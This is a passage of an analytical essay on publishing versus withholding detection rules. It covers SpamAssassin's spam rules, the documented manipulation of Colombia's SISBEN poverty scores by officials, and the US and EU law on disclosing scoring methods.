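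The developers concluded that spammers had worked out AOL's system by trial and error, possibly by sending mail to test accounts. Lowd and Meek modelled this attack, and the spammers needed neither AOL's code nor a published description to carry it out. The documentation shows that AOL's secrecy failed, but not how long it had worked. Razor had already made the general method public, which may have helped the spammers, since they only had to guess that AOL was doing something similar.

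### Attention and the cost of change

The developers' examples fit the basic model of manipulation cost if the adversary also has to notice the rule.

| Detector | Could spammers read it? | What evasion required | What the developers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My Wife, Jody" | yes | changing a few words | still matched after many years |
| Rules posted to the users' list | yes, and the post drew attention to them | not stated | usually lost about 80% within 16 hours |
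| MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS | yes | a changed spam program | declined slowly over a year |
| Blocklist of hijacked computers | yes | another way to deliver the mail | "effectively unevadable" |
| AOL's fingerprint system | no | adding random text | spammers got past it |

The public chain-letter rule lasted while AOL's secret system didn't, though both were easy to evade. AOL's filter covered far more mailboxes, so evading it was worth more. The chain-letter rule is an odd test, however, because people who forward chain letters copy them word for word and may never have heard of a spam filter. The rule's survival shows that some senders don't adapt, but not that an adversary read the rule and ignored it.

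The boundary rule shows that the difficulty of evasion depends on who controls the software. A programmer could probably change the boundary's format in minutes. But most spammers no longer wrote their own programs, so they had to wait for the maker to notice the rule, fix the program and release a new version, and then install it. SpamAssassin's developers estimate this delay at up to several months, and say that many spammers kept using old versions for years. A defender could therefore publish rules about message structure with less risk than rules about wording, which any spammer can edit.

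### Why the developers publish anyway

Mason replied to Wilton that the loss of effectiveness was a real problem but unavoidable, since the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts SpamAssassin, requires open development. He would keep information secret if it could help convict a major spammer, because a conviction does more good than any filter. He saw less point in keeping a secret that would only improve filtering at a few sites for a few months. Spammers might change their methods anyway because of pressure from other filters, as they had with AOL, and somebody else might rediscover the secret.

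Mason also counted forced changes as a benefit. Each one makes work for the spam program's author and annoys paying customers, while people with pirated copies remain exposed. This is a general-payoff argument, since the defender benefits from the spammer's trouble even if the new version gets through. Mason still withheld some techniques, mentioning at the end that there were others but adding, "let's not talk about them here".

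Publication also lets outsiders test a rule on mail its author has never seen, which the developers say often exposes weaknesses in rules that look excellent on a small collection. Reviewers can still miss simple mistakes. Wagner (2010) reported in *Y2K10 Rule Bug* that on 1 January 2010, a rule meant to catch dates in the future began to match most mail. It could add 3.6 points to a legitimate message's score, leaving it only 1.4 points below the spam threshold. The faulty rule had been public in every version from 3.2.0 to 3.2.5. After the developers corrected it, users could get the fix through sa-update without waiting for another release.

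Mason hoped that openness would attract contributors too. After he gave a talk on spam forensics at a hacker conference in San Diego, he found quite a few people who were already studying spam on their own. But the SpamAssassin rules debate had started partly because good rules were in short supply, and Duncan Findlay, another developer, complained that people who wrote rules for their own use wouldn't go through the elaborate process of submitting them.

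Honest senders also use the rules. According to *Content, trigger words and subject lines* (2012), a post on an email-delivery blog, the marketing company HubSpot took its list of words to avoid in subject lines from SpamAssassin. Newsletter writers who follow such advice resemble the creditworthy loan applicants who adapt to a published rule. If the filter's rules were hidden, these writers would have to guess which words to avoid.

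### Replacing rules faster

Mason's remedy for the lost effectiveness was to publish new rules quickly enough to keep up with spammers' changes. At the time, rules came out only with new versions of the software, which could take many months, so users often got a rule after its most effective period had passed. With sa-update, the developers could distribute a rule "potentially within minutes". Scoring was harder to speed up, because the best weight for a new rule depends on all the others. The developers considered assigning provisional weights by formula, but agreed that the perceptron worked better.

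Mason also wrote a program to generate rules. It collected short phrases from recent spam and discarded any that appeared even once in legitimate mail. It then lengthened each remaining phrase one character at a time in both directions, as long as the phrase still matched the same messages.

By August 2007, Mason was running this program daily on about four days of spam (Mason 2007, *Rule Discovery Progress Update*). He left out messages that already scored more than 10, to focus the program on spam the filter was missing. One day's run compared 3,517 spam messages with text from more than 50,000 legitimate ones and produced 28 rules. Mason checked the rules by hand and rarely had to remove one. Published rules can reveal where the defender gets its data, and the few he removed would have exposed the addresses of spamtraps, mailboxes that exist only to collect spam.

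In tests on five collections, the rules matched 69,879 of 558,338 spam messages (12.5%) and two legitimate messages. The share of spam matched ranged from 3.5% to 32.8%, partly because some collections were old. Two of the collections came from Mason's mail, which had also supplied examples for the rules, so those two results may somewhat overstate how well the rules work.

Later that month, in *Test my auto-generated ruleset* (2007), Mason offered the rules to the public through their own update channel, and he soon considered them ready for everyday use. The project called them the "sought" ruleset and refreshed them every four hours, according to SpamAssassin's *The "sought" ruleset*.

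Wilton's figures suggest that faster updates could more than double the rules' average effectiveness. If every rule lost 80% of its remaining effectiveness every 16 hours, and each update replaced it with an equally good new one, rules replaced daily would average 38% of their full effect. Rules replaced every four hours would average 82%. As in the mail provider's cycle with the spammer, the result depends on which side responds faster. The real gain would have been smaller, because the program only turned a phrase into a rule if it appeared in at least 1% of a four-day sample.

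Replacing rules quickly also takes ongoing work by people and machines. The project has retired the sought ruleset and tells users not to install it. SARE, a separate volunteer collection of rules, ended in 2009. The official updates have stalled too. The bug report *No rule updates since 2011-11-02* records one interruption, and in March 2023 a user reported on the SpamAssassin bug tracker that no new rules had arrived for more than 15 days. During a stall, the public rules stay fixed, so spammers have more time to find ways around them.

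According to SpamAssassin's latest status report, rule updates are continuing smoothly despite low to moderate project activity, but attackers frequently flood the update server with traffic. Whoever is responsible, an adversary who could stop the updates would not need to keep finding new ways past the rules.

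## Government scoring rules: a poverty index in Colombia and the dispute over secrecy

In Colombia, officials who received the formula for a poverty score could change the records used to calculate it, whereas a spammer who reads SpamAssassin's rules can change only their own messages. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that soon after the officials received the formula, suspiciously many families began to score just low enough to qualify for public benefits.

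### How the score worked

The index is called SISBEN, from the Spanish for System of Beneficiary Selection. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, and a computer program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score combined housing, utilities, education and demographics, which included income per person. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. After 2002, the score also determined access to other programmes, such as educational subsidies and food for the elderly. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality scheduled the interviews and processed the answers itself.

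At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews around mayoral elections, especially before the 1997 election. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators, rather than to families, in a presentation that it also distributed as a pamphlet.

### A sudden drop at 47

Families' circumstances vary gradually, so about as many should score just above 47 as just below. If the number of families drops suddenly at exactly 47, somebody has probably been manipulating scores. Camacho and Conover estimated the drop for each year from urban records covering about 18 million people. They apparently expressed each drop in percentage points of that year's records.

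| Year | Drop at 47 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The first four figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the rest are significant at the 1% level.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers to find out where the false information had entered. Most matched the recorded scores, and the number of families still dropped at a score of 47, so the false information was mostly in the answers. The manipulation was cruder in some municipalities. Four recorded whole-number scores that the formula cannot produce, all below the cutoff, and eight recorded an improbable zero on every component for 14,354 families.

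Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month with identical results on all four components. Where such matches were most common, they found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker handled them all, which suggests central organisation.

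Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people, in a country of some 40 million, had their scores changed. That number equals a third of the people who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. The 415,000 people with suspicious answers make up 14% of the three million, so most of the estimate must rest on less direct evidence.

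### Other explanations for the drop

Camacho and Conover tested whether the formula itself produces more scores just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it. They counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible sets of answers lead to each score, and found no jump at the cutoff.

A recession in 1999, when the economy shrank by 4.2%, might have made more families poor. To check, researchers applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain by appearing poor. None of the surveys showed a drop at 47, though the last took place four years after the recession and could have missed a temporary effect.

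There is also little evidence that municipalities became better at finding poor families, or that poorer municipalities held their interviews later. The average poverty of the municipalities holding interviews did not rise significantly. Within municipalities, the number of interviews in each class of neighbourhood stayed roughly constant outside election periods, apart from a slight rise after 2000 in the very poorest areas. Even if targeting had improved, it would have lowered scores generally, without producing a drop exactly at the cutoff.

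### What the formula changed for local politicians

Camacho and Conover explain the timing with a model of a mayor who wants votes. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's next candidate or run for another office later. The mayor can hold more interviews before an election or cheat by lowering the scores of people above the cutoff. If the cost of each tactic rises with its square, the mayor's best choices are

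- share of people above the cutoff whose scores the mayor lowers: p = K(1 − F)/c
- share of interviews held before the election: n = KF/η

where F is the share of people at or below the cutoff, and c and η set the costs of cheating and of early interviews. K combines the closeness of the election, the value of winning and the benefit to each voter. Knowing the formula makes cheating easier, which lowers c. If c halves, the mayor lowers twice as many scores.

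The model also shows why the timing cannot establish how much harm the release did. The share of early interviews, n, does not depend on c, so easier cheating cannot explain why the election peaks in interviews disappeared after 1997. Camacho and Conover's other explanation is that voters had learned they needed a low score, not just an interview. Learning this would also have made a lowered score more valuable to them, and so increased cheating even without the pamphlet. Comparing municipalities that received the formula with ones that never did could have separated the two effects, but Camacho and Conover had no such comparison group.

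Officials already had the program that calculated the scores. They could presumably have entered trial answers until a set gave a low score, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer submits test messages. The lack of a drop before 1998 suggests that few did. The pamphlet may therefore have worked partly by drawing attention to something officials could have found out anyway, like a post to SpamAssassin's mailing list.

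Cheating varied with local politics in the way the model predicts. In the six months before an election, an increase of one standard deviation in political competition was associated with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in the drop at the cutoff. Camacho and Conover found no such relationship in the preceding six months or a year earlier. The drop was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, which they use as measures of the disincentive to cheat. These relationships are modest, and the first is based on only 132 observations. In the published version of the study, Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the early timing of interviews as strategic and the later manipulation of scores as corrupt.

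### A secret formula and more checks

Colombia began a second census in 2003 with a different questionnaire and a new formula, which the government kept secret. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Because these changes happened at the same time, a fall in manipulation would not have shown that secrecy worked. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents some manipulation by individuals even in the second census.

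The fourth version of SISBEN relies more on checking people's answers. According to the Colombian foundation Karisma, the national planning department added a prediction of people's "income-generating capacity" and arranged to verify their answers against 34 public and private databases. Such checks make false answers harder to get away with, whether or not people know the formula. Karisma criticizes the new formula as an attempt to reduce the number of poor people who could get benefits.

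### Four prerequisites for serious gaming

Colombia's experience seems to support a common legal argument that scoring rules should be secret because people will game any rule they can read. The usual examples are tax audits and airport security, where cheats or terrorists could use the selection criteria to avoid attention. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that this danger is real but much rarer than decision-makers claim.

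Cofone and Strandburg treat organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public. This creates a principal–agent problem, in which someone who acts for others has different interests from theirs and can hide what they are doing. An organisation that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy may be protecting a useful rule, but it may also be hiding bias or careless design. For example, Cofone and Strandburg would be suspicious of an agency that tolerates many undeserved approvals but refuses to publish its rule for fear of causing more.

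They define gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that gives people favourable decisions they don't deserve. Becoming better qualified in response to a rule is not gaming, nor is correcting a mistaken refusal. By this definition, a creditworthy applicant who raises a score to meet a lender's high published threshold is not gaming, although the effort may still be wasteful.

A disclosure can seriously increase gaming only if it meets four prerequisites:

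1. The rule uses stand-ins for what the decision-maker really wants to know, and they are loose enough to exploit.
2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change enough to improve their chances.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them more eligible or reflecting their eligibility more accurately, which excludes features that cause the outcome.

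SISBEN meets these prerequisites much more clearly for the officials who processed the answers than for the families who gave them.

| Prerequisite | Families | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Loose stand-ins | Yes. Housing and schooling indicate need only roughly. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Changeable characteristics | Partly. Interviewers saw the home and asked for documents, though there were stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing children. | Yes. They could alter any answer in the file. |
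| Worth the cost | Doubtful for walls or floors, more likely for a small lie near the cutoff. | Yes. They could reuse one set of answers for thousands of people and win votes. |
| No gain in true eligibility | Yes, unless the family was poor and the score was wrong. | Yes, with the same exception. |

Camacho and Conover acknowledge that if the people whose scores fell were truly in need, the manipulation improved welfare and the country needed a better index.

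Cofone and Strandburg's prerequisites concern people who change their own characteristics. The first prerequisite is unnecessary when officials can falsify the records, because even a perfect measure of poverty gives a false score if someone enters false answers. A secret formula offers some protection against such officials, but controls on data entry address the problem more directly.

Cofone and Strandburg also treat accuracy as a clue to whether a rule is easy to game. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. Requiring five years of volunteering for ten hours a week is accurate and hard to fake, while requiring a single ten-hour stint is neither. They conclude that decision-makers can usually publish highly accurate rules safely and lose little by publishing very inaccurate ones. The decision is harder for moderately accurate rules, and secrecy may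 be the best available policy for some of them.

A rule that is accurate while secret may not stay accurate once people know it. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of police who identify gang members by watching their hideout. The method works almost perfectly until the gang learns of it and moves. In the Kenyan experiment, the rule with the most predictive power also lost the most from publication. A defender therefore needs to know why a rule is accurate, and especially how hard it would be for people to change what the rule measures without changing what it is meant to detect.

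### The American exemption for law-enforcement methods

Under American law, agencies need much less evidence to withhold some detection rules. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to federal records, subject to exemptions. Exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold law-enforcement information that would disclose "techniques and procedures" for investigations or prosecutions. They can also withhold guidelines for investigations or prosecutions if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

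Courts disagree about whether that condition applies to techniques as well as guidelines, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act. Most have required or applied it, but the federal appeals courts for the Second and Ninth Circuits protect techniques without it. The appeals court for the District of Columbia calls the condition a "relatively low bar". An agency has to show logically how release might create a risk that somebody would get round the law, but not exactly how they would do it. Techniques the public already knows well, such as wiretaps, ordinarily get no protection.

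Since 2016, the Act has also required agencies to foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects before withholding a record. A trial court in the District of Columbia has held that this requirement does not make Exemption 7(E) harder to use.

The exemption probably covers many detection rules. In 2022, the Second Circuit held that protected techniques include the triggers for using an enforcement method, and a score that selects tax returns for audit seems to be such a trigger. In a 2012 case summarised by the Department of Justice, a court let the State Department refuse to release codes from a law-enforcement database. The codes were not techniques themselves, but releasing them would have disclosed guidelines and risked circumvention. A formula for awarding benefits, like SISBEN's, fits the exemption less well, though a rule for selecting claims for fraud investigation might qualify.

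An agency using the exemption does not have to meet the third prerequisite by showing that evasion would be worthwhile. Where courts protect techniques automatically, it does not even have to show a risk of evasion. Contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, the law allows enforcement to depend on secret methods. That is reasonable when one disclosure could ruin an investigation, but requiring so little of agencies also makes it easy for them to hide a detector that works badly.

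### The European right to an explanation

European Union law gives more weight to the person judged under the rule. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the regulation's preamble, this right should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them should not mean refusing all information.

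The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

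CK challenged that refusal, and the court hearing her case appointed an expert to decide what she needed. The expert's minimum was

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated with the same rule. Disclosing that list would have come close to publishing the exact rule.

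The CJEU required an explanation, but not necessarily the formula. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the duty as explaining the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). Austrian law had generally barred access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, which is hard to reconcile with assessing each claim.

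The company objected on the grounds of trade secrets. The four prerequisites suggest that gaming would also have been a weak objection, because the expert's examples of the data behind CK's score were her date of birth, address and sex, which are mostly difficult or impossible to change. Explanations could be riskier for a score based on behaviour. If many applicants compared their explanations, they might reconstruct much of the rule, as the German campaigners tried to do with the SCHUFA credit score.

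### Showing the rule to auditors

The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets could also protect rules that people might game. When publishing a rule would meaningfully increase gaming but somebody still needs to check whether the decision-maker is serving the public, Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing it only to overseers. The overseer could be an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court that examines the rule in private.

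Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, everyone would still see how often the rule wrongly accepts or refuses people in different groups, and how its decisions are distributed. These figures would do little to help people obtain a better result. If they looked suspicious, the decision-maker would have to justify them or disclose more. An organisation that did not know its error rates would have to estimate them, and Cofone and Strandburg suggest that regulators might ban an algorithm whose operator cannot supply even an estimate.

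Auditors can have conflicting interests too. Cofone and Strandburg recommend paying attention to who funds auditors, and think government agencies are better suited to checking private companies than to checking other parts of government. An auditor may also need to understand both data science and the field where the rule is used, and people who know both can be hard to find.

Colombia also disclosed its formula to a limited audience, officials who processed the data, some of whom worked for politicians seeking votes. An outside auditor could have used the formula to detect false records, as Camacho and Conover later did.

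Finding the drop at 47 required only the scores and the cutoff. If the government had published the number of families at each score every year, anyone could have seen the drop in 1998 without learning how the formula weighted each answer. But officials who knew people were watching for a drop could have spread the false scores further below 47, so auditors might need to keep some of their tests secret.
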